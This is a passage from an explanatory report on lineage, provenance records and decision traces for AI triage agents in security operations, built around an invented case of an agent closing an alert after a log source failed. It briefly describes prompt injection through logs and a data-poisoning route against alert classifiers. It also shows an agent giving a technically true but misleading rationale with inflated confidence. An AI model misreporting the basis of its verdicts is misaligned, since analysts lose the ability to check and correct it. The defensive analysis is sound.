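Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* for NIST. The principles are:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output. This principle sets no standard of quality.
2. **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, which is close to faithfulness.
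4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The agent in the invented case met the first two by giving a readable reason. It may have met the third, if the travel record did decide the verdict. It failed the fourth, because it recommended closing the alert even though one of its main sources had stopped sending data.

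NIST's broader *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) organizes risk management into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system's context and risks), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). It also distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which people often confuse. Transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the output means to the user. A decision trace mainly serves transparency. The framework sets no minimum performance level, so a company can carry out all four functions and still accept a tool that misses many attacks.

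In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and defending against attackers who use AI. A triage agent is used for defense, but it also needs protection because an attacker who can write text into a log may be able to influence the agent that reads it.

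### Joint guidance on agents and data

Security agencies from the United States and allied countries have also published joint guides. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) covers the use of AI, including AI agents, in industrial control systems. It advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure that a plant can continue safely if the AI fails. A SOC that protects a factory could apply the same advice before it lets an agent disconnect machines.

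*AI Data Security* (2025), from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the most specific about lineage. It covers data used to operate AI as well as to train it, so it applies to the logs and travel records that an agent consults. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from and how it moves through an AI system. They advise keeping this history in a cryptographically signed database, with a ledger of changes that allows additions but not deletions.

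They also recommend digitally signing the data. A digital signature is a code that lets a recipient check who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since. The organization signs the original data, and whoever makes a later change signs the new version. An intruder who edited old sign-in logs to hide a stolen account would also have to steal a signing key to produce a valid signature.

A signature does not show that data is true or current. The travel record in the invented case could have carried a valid signature and still been three weeks old. Signatures also don't reveal that a collector has stopped, because it then sends nothing to sign.

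## Recording where the data came from and what was done to it

It would have helped the night-shift analyst to know that the travel record was three weeks old and that the remote-access logs had stopped at 01:50. Nobody can work out either fact from the agent's recommendation. Software has to record them while the data is moving, because six months later someone may have overwritten the travel record and the SIEM may have deleted the logs.

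### From sensor to model input

A sign-in passes through six stages before a model receives it, and any of them can alter or lose it.

1. The sensor, here the sign-in server, writes a log entry. Lineage starts with the server's name, its software version and the time on its own clock.
2. The collector forwards the entry. If it adds an arrival time and a running number, a jump in the numbers reveals lost entries.
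3. The parser splits the line of text into named fields. Products name the same field differently, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives `src_ip` and `sourceAddress` as an example. The SOC should record the parser's version and keep the original line, so that it can repeat the step if the parser made a mistake.
4. Enrichment adds information from other systems, such as travel records. It needs two dates: when the lookup happened and when someone last updated the record. In the invented case the lookup was seconds old and the record three weeks old.
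5. The SIEM stores the result. The SOC should record which filters dropped entries and when the SIEM will delete the rest.
6. Software assembles the model's input. For a classifier this is a row of measurements, and for an agent it is the text of the alert (the agent's own searches belong in the decision trace). The SOC should store the values themselves, because a second lookup next month may return different ones.

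Filtering can happen well before stage 5. The Australian Signals Directorate describes pre-processing at the source, at a point where software copies the logs, and on entry to the SIEM. An entry dropped at the source never reaches the SIEM, so an analyst can explain its absence only from the filter's settings.

Lineage also can't reveal a source that nobody connected. The same guidance gives the example of an organization that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage accounts and sign-ins. The lineage for those ten may be perfect while an attacker is active on one of the other two. A SOC therefore needs a separate inventory of expected sources to compare with those sending data.

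### Training data and analysts' verdicts

A classifier's training data starts as the same logs. Someone labels each old alert as an attack or as harmless. An engineer filters the alerts, for example by removing duplicates and discarding most of the harmless ones, then freezes the result as a numbered dataset version and trains a model version on it. The filtering record is still needed long afterwards, because an analyst who wants to convert a score of 0.90 into a local probability has to know what share of the training alerts were attacks.

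Many labels are the verdicts analysts entered when they closed alerts. In the invented case, the analyst who accepts the agent's advice also labels a stolen account "harmless" in the training data. At the next retraining, the classifier that rightly scored the alert 0.90 learns that similar sign-ins are harmless.

Because attacks are so rare, a few such labels can do a lot of damage. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and an attack rate of 0.01% sees about 365 attacks a year among 3.65 million alerts. If analysts wrongly close 73 of those attacks, only 0.002% of all labels are wrong, but the classifier learns to treat a fifth of the known attacks as harmless.

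A label's lineage should include who assigned it, when, on what evidence, and whether that person investigated independently or accepted a model's recommendation. Without that last detail, a new model may be trained on an earlier model's mistakes because they look like human judgments. Engineers who have this record can exclude labels that came from accepted recommendations or give them less weight.

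Attackers can also corrupt labels, which is known as data poisoning. If an intruder takes over an analyst's account and marks hundreds of old attacks as harmless, lineage makes the tampering fairly easy to find, since all the changes come from one account. A patient attacker could instead trigger the same odd but harmless activity every night for two months. Analysts would correctly close each alert, and the model would learn to ignore the pattern before the attacker used it for theft. Lineage records would not reveal this attack, because every label would be true and properly documented.

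When an investigation shows that an old verdict was wrong, correcting the ticket doesn't change any model already trained on that verdict. An engineer has to trace the verdict to every dataset version that contains it as a label and every model version trained on those datasets, then decide whether to retrain.

### The W3C PROV model

Each system along these paths has its own log format, so lineage needs a common vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one called PROV in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a log entry. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. PROV's "agent" is therefore a much broader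 term than "AI agent" in a SOC.

Relations connect the three. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity, and one entity *wasDerivedFrom* another. The invented case looks like this in PROV's notation, with the `ex:` attributes made up for the purpose:

```
entity(alert)
entity(travel_record, [ex:age_days="21"])
entity(remote_access_logs, [ex:newest_entry="01:50"])
entity(recommendation, [ex:verdict="close"])
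activity(investigation)
agent(triage_agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

used(investigation, alert)
used(investigation, travel_record)
used(investigation, remote_access_logs)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, investigation)
wasAssociatedWith(investigation, triage_agent)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, travel_record)
```

Software can write all of these lines automatically except the last. Moreau and Missier point out that an activity may use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. Their example is a painter who mixes a color and never applies it to the canvas. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish it. The agent certainly read the travel record, but that doesn't show that the record affected the verdict, so a product that writes *wasDerivedFrom* for everything the agent opened does so without enough evidence. Whether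 the record had an effect is a question of faithfulness, and someone has to test it.

None of PROV's core relations describes data that never arrived. The dead collector shows up in the list above only because someone stored the time of the newest entry as an attribute of the logs.

PROV also lets people group statements into a bundle and record who wrote the bundle and when. An auditor might trust these twelve lines less if the agent's vendor compiled them a week after the theft.

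### Why a row appeared and where a value came from

Database researchers have defined more precisely what it means for one record to come from another. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes the source data that influenced a result's existence ("why") from the source locations that the result's data came from ("where").

Suppose a SIEM search matches sign-ins with travel records and returns a single row: this employee, this country, traveling. It found one sign-in, *s*, and two travel records that fit, an old booking *t₁* and a newer calendar entry *t₂*. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, use the term "witness" for a set of input records that is enough to make the row appear. The why-provenance here consists of two witnesses:

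{ {*s*, *t₁*}, {*s*, *t₂*} }

If the old booking is out of date, the row is still supported, because the second witness doesn't include that booking. A plain list of the three records would not show this. The where-provenance of the country in that row is one cell, the country field of *s*. If the country is wrong, an engineer should check that cell first.

Where-provenance can depend on how someone wrote the search. The employee's name appears in both the sign-in and the travel record, and a search can copy it from either one with the same result. Two products may therefore correctly give different origins for the same value.

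Neither kind of provenance helps with a search that finds nothing. Cheney and colleagues treat the lineage of a row that isn't in the result as undefined, so the agent's empty search of the remote-access logs has no source records to inspect. A rule that alerts on something missing, such as a sign-in without a matching remote-access session, does have lineage, but a very large one. Under the definition that Cheney and colleagues review, each row in the rule's result depends on its own sign-in and on the whole table of sessions, because any entry in that table might have been the match. If the table is incomplete, any row in the result could be wrong.

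### One OpenLineage event

PROV provides a vocabulary but doesn't make a company's software report anything. OpenLineage is an open standard for sending lineage messages as work happens, with ready-made connectors for common data tools. Large providers support it, including Google, whose cloud documentation has an OpenLineage mapping.

According to OpenLineage's *Object Model*, a job is a defined piece of work, a run is one execution of that job, and a dataset is a discrete collection of data, such as a table. Software typically sends one event when a run starts and another when it ends. The fields below come from OpenLineage's *Example Lineage Events* and are filled in for the 02:14 alert.

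| Field | Meaning | Value in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| `eventType` | Stage of the run | `COMPLETE` |
| `eventTime` | When the run reached that stage | 02:16, with date and time zone |
| `runId` | Unique identifier for this run | A long random code |
| `job`: `namespace` and `name` | Which defined task ran | `soc`, `triage_alert` |
| `inputs` | Datasets the run read | Sign-in logs, travel records, remote-access logs |
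| `outputs` | Datasets the run wrote | Recommendations |
| `producer` | Software that sent the event | Address of the logging code |

This event looks healthy because the remote-access table existed and the agent searched it. The warning would be in an optional block, which OpenLineage calls a facet. One facet holds quality measurements for an input, including the row count and each column's highest value, which for the time column would be 01:50. Other facets hold the dataset's version, the text of a database query and the exact version of the job's source code.

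A SOC has to choose carefully what counts as a run. If each investigation is its own run, an engineer can later find which investigations read a particular table. If the software instead reports all of an hour's alerts as a single run, every recommendation from that hour appears to depend on all the data read during the run.

A similar problem arises when one job has several inputs and outputs. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that reads customers and orders and writes a separate summary of each. A program that links every input to every output draws four connections, two of them false. A log-processing job that writes each of 40 sources to its own table would get 1,600 connections, of which only 40 are real. The facet avoids this by listing the actual sources of each output.

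### Table, field or record

Lineage can connect whole tables, individual fields or single records. More detail answers more questions, but the cost rises steeply.

| Level | Cost | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Low: a few events per run | Which recommendations used the failed log source? |
| Field | Moderate: software must analyze each query or program | Which of the classifier's measurements will change if a vendor renames this field? |
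| Record | High: slower processing and more storage, or slow reconstruction later | Which travel record supported this row? |

Software can often work out field-level lineage for a database query from the query's text alone. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) presents a small Python library that does this, because existing tools either slowed queries down or weren't accurate enough. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* separates direct links, where an output value derives from a field, from indirect ones, where a field only affects the result through a filter, match or sort. Indirect links can make the record much larger. If a query filters and sorts on ten fields and writes 50, the connector for Spark, a widely used data-processing system, by default repeats all ten under each of the 50, making 500 entries. A recommended setting stores the ten once.

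Systems can track record-level lineage eagerly or lazily. Eager systems carry extra notes along with the data as they process it, which takes time and space. Lazy systems store nothing extra and reconstruct the lineage on request. Cheney and colleagues note that reconstruction is impossible once the source data is gone. This is a serious limitation for a SOC, which routinely deletes old logs and may discover an intrusion long after it began.

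Lin and Yan (2024) report in *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown* that lazy reconstruction can also take hundreds of times longer than the original query. They present PredTrace, a compromise that saves a few selected intermediate results and later uses them to search the source tables. On 22 standard business queries over 1 GB of data, PredTrace added an average of 35 milliseconds and 4.5 MB per query. Tracing one result back took about a quarter of a second, compared with 22 seconds for an established lazy system.

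PredTrace can also work without saved results, but it may then return records that had no part in the output. On average, 6.6% of the records it returned were false, against 70.7% for a simpler method. Eighteen of the queries returned no false records, but in one query 80% were false. The four queries with errors all contained more complicated conditions, such as looking for rows that have no match. SOCs run such queries all the time, so their error rate would probably be higher than the average. The test data was also only a gigabyte, far less than a SIEM holds.

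Most SOCs don't need record-level lineage for everything. Suppose a SIEM takes in a billion log entries a day. At 100 bytes of lineage per entry, that would add 100 GB daily. If the SOC tracks only the records that reach a model, and each of 10,000 daily recommendations relies on 200 of them, lineage would add only 200 MB. A sensible starting point is table-level lineage for all sources and record-level lineage only for what a model received.

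### What hashes, signatures and versions prove

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a SOC hashes a training dataset in March and gets the same hash in October, the data hasn't changed.

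The hash alone doesn't show who made the file. An intruder who can edit both the dataset and the stored hash can compute a new one. A digital signature fixes this as long as the signing key stays secret.

Dataset versioning uses hashes to distinguish successive states of the data. The engineer freezes each training set, gives it a number and a hash, and records both with every model trained on it. When someone finds a bad label, the team can tell which models were trained on it. A folder named "latest" doesn't make this possible, because its contents can change between training runs.

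Parsing and enrichment legitimately change the data, so a hash taken at the sensor no longer matches. The SOC can keep the original entry with its hash and sign each new form separately. It can also include each entry's hash in the next entry, forming a chain that reveals deletions from the middle, but reveals deletions from the end only if the SOC stores the latest hash elsewhere. If a collector stops at 01:50, the chain up to that point is still valid, so checking it does not show that later entries are missing.

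A signed dataset can still contain errors, just as a signed travel record can be out of date. If an analyst mislabeled a stolen account before the engineer froze the dataset, the signature will still verify with the wrong label in place.

### How the data goes wrong

Collectors can fail even at the largest providers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software began interrupting log uploads on 2 September 2024. Microsoft had triggered the bug while fixing another one in its log collection service. The affected logs included sign-ins from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and alerts in Sentinel, its SIEM. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce even a partial workaround, and some of the data cannot be recovered. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the partial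 loss lasted more than two weeks.

Only some of the uploading programs failed, so many customers would have seen fewer log entries instead of none. A check for whether a source had sent anything in the last hour would have passed. Comparing each source's volume with its usual level for that hour and weekday is more likely to catch a partial loss, though low-volume sources will cause false alarms.

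Wrong clocks are harder to notice because no entries are missing. If the sign-in server's clock runs an hour fast, it records a 02:14 sign-in as 03:14, and a search for remote-access sessions around 03:14 covers the wrong hour. The fault shows up as a steady gap between the time in each entry and the time it arrived, or as entries dated later than they arrived. A time-zone mistake produces the same pattern, with a gap of whole hours.

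A parser usually breaks after a vendor changes its log format. Entries still arrive in normal numbers, but a field that used to contain an address is now empty, and every rule that reads it stops triggering. A jump in the share of empty values is the clearest sign. A classifier's scores may also all shift slightly on the day of the update, which an engineer could easily mistake for a change in attackers' behavior.

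Stale enrichment data can be detected only by its age, because it doesn't change data volumes or leave fields empty. The travel record in the invented case was complete and well formed, but out of date. The SOC therefore needs a maximum age for each kind of record. Three weeks may be fine for an employee's department but is far too long for their whereabouts.

Threat reports, which list addresses and files that attackers have used, often repeat one another. An agent may find a domain in five reports and treat it as well confirmed, although four of them copied the fifth. Signs of copying are identical wording, the same typing errors, or publication within hours of one another. PROV can record that one report quotes another or identify a report's primary source. The agent's software can then count the five reports as one.

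Customers using a vendor's model can often trace a recommendation back only to the model's version number. The vendor may not disclose which alerts the model was trained on, who labeled them or whether they came from similar companies. Customers tend to notice the problem when the model's output changes without explanation after an update, or when results are poor on systems that the training data presumably didn't include. Most SOC tools fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a customer who wants this information has to ask for it in the contract.

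### Recalling recommendations after a failure

A manufacturer that finds a faulty part uses its records to recall only the cars that contain it. A SOC can do the same with recommendations. Suppose a log source fails for eight hours in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, spread evenly. The number of recommendations in that window is

10,000 × 8/24 ≈ 3,333.

If lineage shows that 12% of the 3,333 used the failed source, about 400 need review. At half an hour each, that is 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Without lineage, the SOC would have to review all 3,333, which would take about 208 shifts, so it would probably check only a few.

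The 400 investigations must include those that searched the source and found nothing. A system that records only the entries it retrieved would omit them and the 02:14 alert.

The affected period may also be longer than eight hours. If the agent always searches the previous 24 hours and the missing entries never arrive, a search made 20 hours after the repair still covers part of the gap. The affected period is then 32 hours, with about 13,333 recommendations, and 12% of those is 1,600. If the collector kept the entries and delivered them when it restarted, the original estimate of 400 is about right.

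At the attack rate of 0.01% cited earlier, 400 alerts have about a 4% chance of containing at least one attack. That estimate doesn't apply if an intruder stopped the collector on purpose, so the team should first find out why it failed. The team can then start with the alerts that the agent closed, since an analyst has probably already looked at the escalated ones. If the logs can be recovered, software can repeat the searches and pass on only the cases where it finds something new.

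The recall also misses attacks that never raised an alert because the detection rule needed the missing logs. These attacks produced no recommendation to trace, so the team has to rerun its detection rules on the recovered data to find them.

### Lineage through models and retrieval systems

Recent research has mostly improved lineage tracking in the code that prepares data for a model. Engineers usually write this code in Python with several libraries, and *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) reports that no good option exists for tracking data across them. Following every variable in memory would work in principle, but it takes a lot of computation and storage. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes software that intercepts each operation on a table, so engineers don't have to add tracking commands by hand.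 Comparing the table before and after every operation takes a lot of memory, so the software uses shortcuts where it can. A filter, for instance, leaves the row numbers unchanged, so the software can match rows by number without storing both versions in full.

With this kind of tracking, a SOC could see which old alerts went into a training set. It couldn't trace each alert's effect through training, because every alert slightly adjusts the same large set of internal numbers. A SOC can therefore use lineage to find every model trained on a mislabeled alert, but not to determine whether that label changed a particular verdict. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that alert, which is feasible for a small classifier but far too expensive for a large language model.

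Retrieval systems are easier to trace. They search documents such as playbooks and past incident reports, and add the most relevant passages to the language model's input. The software can record each passage it adds, along with its document, version and date. The date matters because the search index may still hold a passage from January after someone rewrote the playbook in March. As with the travel record, this record shows that the model received the passage, but not whether the passage influenced the answer.

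Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose extending the chain in both directions with a "decision–action lineage". It runs from source data through retrieval, recommendation, decision and action to the effects, and on to the new data those effects create. Each handoff between AI agents gets its own entry. In a SOC, this would connect the analyst's wrong verdict to the label it became and the model trained on it. They describe the term as their own working vocabulary, so a customer can't yet ask a vendor to comply with it the way they could with a published standard.

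An OpenLineage proposal for explicit lineage covers jobs that get data from an outside service with no known dataset behind it. The lineage record can list the job itself as the origin of the result and describe what the job did. A SOC could record a vendor's threat score this way, so that an engineer tracing the score back would see where the company's knowledge of its source ends.

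## Recording the steps by which a recommendation was reached

Data lineage can show that the remote-access logs stopped at 01:50, but the decision trace should record the agent's searches and their results. Without a trace, investigators have to rely on the agent's own rationale. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes such rationales as both the most detailed account available and the least reliable.

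### What to store

| Field | What to store | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Its identifier and the exact text the agent received | What did the agent know at the start? |
| Software versions | Versions of the agent program, its prompt (standing instructions) and its tool list | Had someone changed the instructions that week? |
| Model | The model name the SOC requested and the name the vendor returned | Which model answered? |
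| Settings | Temperature, seed, length limits, maximum number of searches | Did the agent finish, or did it hit a limit? |
| Each query | The tool, the exact arguments and the start and end times | What did the agent look for, and over which hours? |
| Query status | Error, empty, complete or cut off | Did the search fail, or did it find nothing? |
| Query result | The records, their number and the time of the source's newest entry | What evidence did the agent have? |
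| Intermediate verdicts | Each provisional verdict, with its confidence and time | At which step did the verdict change? |
| Final verdict | Verdict, confidence, rationale and the record behind each citation | What did the analyst read? |
| Human action | Who accepted or overruled it, when, why, and what they opened first | Did anyone check? |
| Later outcome | Any correction, with its date and evidence | Was the verdict right? |

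Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and a seed fixes the starting point for the random numbers.

A version number is useful only if someone keeps the old versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends versioning prompts, document indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules, and recording who made each change and when. It also recommends keeping approvals in the same record, because companies often leave them in email threads.

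The recorded query should be the one that ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores the action a model proposed separately from the command the software executed, since a filter or a bug may have changed the action before it ran.

Query status needs more values than "success" and "failure". *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) separately counts the queries its agent planned, those that ran without an error and those that returned at least one row. The agent's software also returns at most five rows per query, so a five-row result may be complete or may be the start of a much longer list. The table includes the status "cut off" to distinguish these two cases.

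The record of a run should include a lookup table that matches each citation to its source, because an agent may cite a label such as "in-3" that means nothing once the run is over. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave language models saved logs from simulated banking agents and asked which record each citation referred to. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a lookup table that the researchers had withheld. One model, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of them and was right in 22. Correct guesses make the missing table easy to overlook, but an investigator can't present a guess as a finding.

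### The trace of the 02:14 alert

This is a shortened trace of the invented case:

```
alert      02:14 sign-in from new country, 4.2 GB downloaded, score 0.90
software   agent 3.2 | prompt "sign-in triage" v14 | tool list v7
model      requested: model-a | returned: model-a-2026-09
settings   temperature 0.2 | seed 42 | at most 10 searches

02:14:40   QUERY 1  travel records, this employee
           COMPLETE 1 record, last updated 21 days ago
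02:15:02   INTERIM  harmless, confidence 0.70
02:15:05   QUERY 2  remote-access logs, this account, 02:00 to 02:15
           ERROR    timed out after 10 seconds
02:15:18   QUERY 3  same search, second attempt
       >>> EMPTY    0 records | newest entry in source: 01:50 <<<
02:15:41   FINAL    close, confidence 0.85
           "The employee is traveling. No suspicious remote access found."
           citations: travel record only

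02:21:10   HUMAN    night-shift analyst accepted; opened rationale only
outcome    (blank until someone corrects the verdict)
```

The rationale is true, since the agent found no suspicious remote access, but it would have read the same if the logs had been complete and the account had never connected. The trace shows that the source's newest entry is from 01:50 and the search covers 02:00 to 02:15, so the source held no data for those 15 minutes. Ordinary software can compare these times and warn the analyst before anyone closes the alert.

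The agent's confidence also rose from 0.70 to 0.85 after the search returned no results. This suggests that the agent treated missing data as evidence for its conclusion, although the trace can't prove what caused the increase.

If the software had stored Query 2 and Query 3 as "no results", an engineer would have lost a useful clue. A timeout suggests an overloaded or broken system, while an empty result from a healthy source may be evidence that nothing happened.

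### What traces revealed about five agent designs

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, examined the traces of 6,235 investigations and found that agents closed alerts from real attacks after their searches returned nothing. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. An agent receives one alert and must decide what to search for before closing or escalating it. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack.

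The researchers ran five common designs on every alert, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- **ReAct** makes up to five, choosing each one after seeing the last result.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- **Self-Refine** investigates, criticizes its own verdict and revises it.
- **Chain-of-Verification** writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and revises.

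The share of attacks missed ranged from 40.4% for Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, to 70.2% for Chain-of-Verification, which processed more than six times as much text per alert.

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five designs, 1,148 alerts were closed after investigations that found no records, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so these closures were no better than closing alerts at random.

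The empty searches may not have caused all of these errors, because an attack that leaves few records is harder to recognize anyway. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79, of the 120 attack alerts for which both found records. ReAct ended up with no records much more often, which partly explains why its extra searching didn't help.

Self-review made more correct verdicts wrong than it fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine found no new record before 74 of its 95 changes, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it already had. The two designs also erred in opposite directions, as Self-Refine's review raised its false positives from 8 to 65 and Chain-of-Verification's review cut the attacks it caught from 121 to 67.

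Four of the five designs also made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. A SOC would want the opposite, because an analyst reviews escalated alerts but may never see closed ones.

A rationale can hide all of these faults. An agent can write "no related malicious activity found" whether it chose its search badly or checked every relevant log. With traces, a SOC can list the closed alerts for which no search returned anything and give them to an analyst. In ALERT-BENCH, these alerts made up about a fifth of all closures and accounted for just over a third of the missed attacks.

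### AIDA: a ledger, a challenger and a stricter standard for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, to avoid these faults. Its four parts share a ledger, a record where they can add entries but can't change old ones.

1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and enters the result in the ledger as records, an empty result or a failure.
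2. After at most five searches, the Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary, a separate call to the language model, challenges the verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
4. The Judge, another separate call, makes the final decision or orders a further round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing, and a search that returns no results isn't enough by itself.

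On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks (7 of 225) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. About 12 of the escalated alerts were harmless. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The Adversary probably contributed less to this than the design suggests. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false alarms, so the Adversary and Judge didn't catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge also never ordered a second round when AIDA used GPT-4.1. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. The extra roles mainly reduced false alarms, and the Adversary's own contribution wasn't statistically significant.

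So the fall in missed attacks came from the Strategist's investigation, and the agent's instructions may explain much of it. The researchers told the agent that wrongly closing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one, that it should try other searches when one returns little, and that for scans and other reconnaissance, the alert's own text may be the only evidence. They could have given the same instructions to any of the five earlier designs.

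That advice applies well to this benchmark. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a website for hidden folders or weaknesses in WordPress, a common publishing system. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of two alerts about an attacker gaining higher privileges, which would usually worry a SOC more than a scan. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but the 3.1% figure is very weak evidence of how AIDA handles attacks other than web scanning.

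The researchers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They also tested it on a second scenario from the same collection, where it caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better or fail in other ways. Results depend heavily on the model. With the same AIDA design, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 9% of the attacks.

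Attacks are also far more common in ALERT-BENCH than in a typical SOC. If AIDA wrongly escalated the same 1.2% of harmless alerts in a SOC with 10,000 alerts and one attack a day, analysts would receive about 117 false escalations daily.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A SOC can take its field names from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and named attributes. One investigation would produce a series of linked spans, one for each call to the model and each search.

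OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines attributes for much of the trace above. `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` hold the names of the model requested and the model that responded. A search gets a span with the operation name `execute_tool`, its arguments in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and its result in `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. `error.type` records errors separately, so an engineer can distinguish a timeout from an empty result.

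But recording the arguments and results is optional, and under the convention, software should not record prompts, messages or model output unless the user turns this on. With the default settings, a SOC's trace would show that Query 3 ran for a few seconds without an error, but not what the agent searched for or that the search found nothing.

The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the agent's version and the prompt's name, but has no attribute for the number of records a search returned, the source's newest entry or the analyst's decision. A SOC has to add these fields itself.

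The names may still change, as the conventions are still marked "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the AI infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by late August. A SOC that adopts the conventions should store their version with each trace, because a field that is later renamed may otherwise look missing.

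Vendors' own trace formats also vary widely in completeness. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) took one example trace from each of six vendor formats and checked how many of seven properties of a decision an investigator could recover. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the formats shared a gap in recording the model's reasoning. One person assessed demonstration files, so the results don't rank the products, but they show that a vendor's claim to support tracing doesn't guarantee that an investigator can recover all seven properties.

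### Making changes to the trace visible

An intruder who controls the SOC's systems and an employee who closed the wrong alert both have reason to edit the trace. Append-only storage helps because the software can add entries but can't change or delete them. An administrator can often bypass this restriction, so a SOC also needs a way to detect changes.

The trace can use the same kind of hash chain as the logs. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, computes

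*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*. If someone changes Query 3 from "empty" to "complete", its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one unless the intruder recomputes them all. The software must always write the same content in exactly the same form. Otherwise a harmless difference, such as the order of two fields, would look like tampering.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such a chain by altering a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. The researchers closed this gap by sealing every 100 entries with a combined hash.

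Neither method reveals an intruder who rewrites the entire log and recomputes every hash, so the SOC still has to keep a recent hash elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish that hash on a public blockchain, at a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. They consider this worthwhile when two organizations disagree and trust no common third party. They find a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, and that is probably all most SOCs need.

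Hash chains protect entries only after the software has written them. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can write false entries from then on, and the chain will preserve them like any others. The chain also can't reveal a search that bypassed the recorder, but an engineer can look for one by comparing the trace with the SIEM's own log of the queries it received.

### Running an old investigation again

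A SOC with a complete trace can try to repeat an agent's investigation, but the agent may reach a different verdict even with the same alert and prompt.

One reason is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a score *z* to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. Suppose the model gives "close" a 60% chance and "escalate" 40% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.2, the setting Tsegai and colleagues used for most designs, "close" rises to 88%, so about one run in eight still produces "escalate". At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

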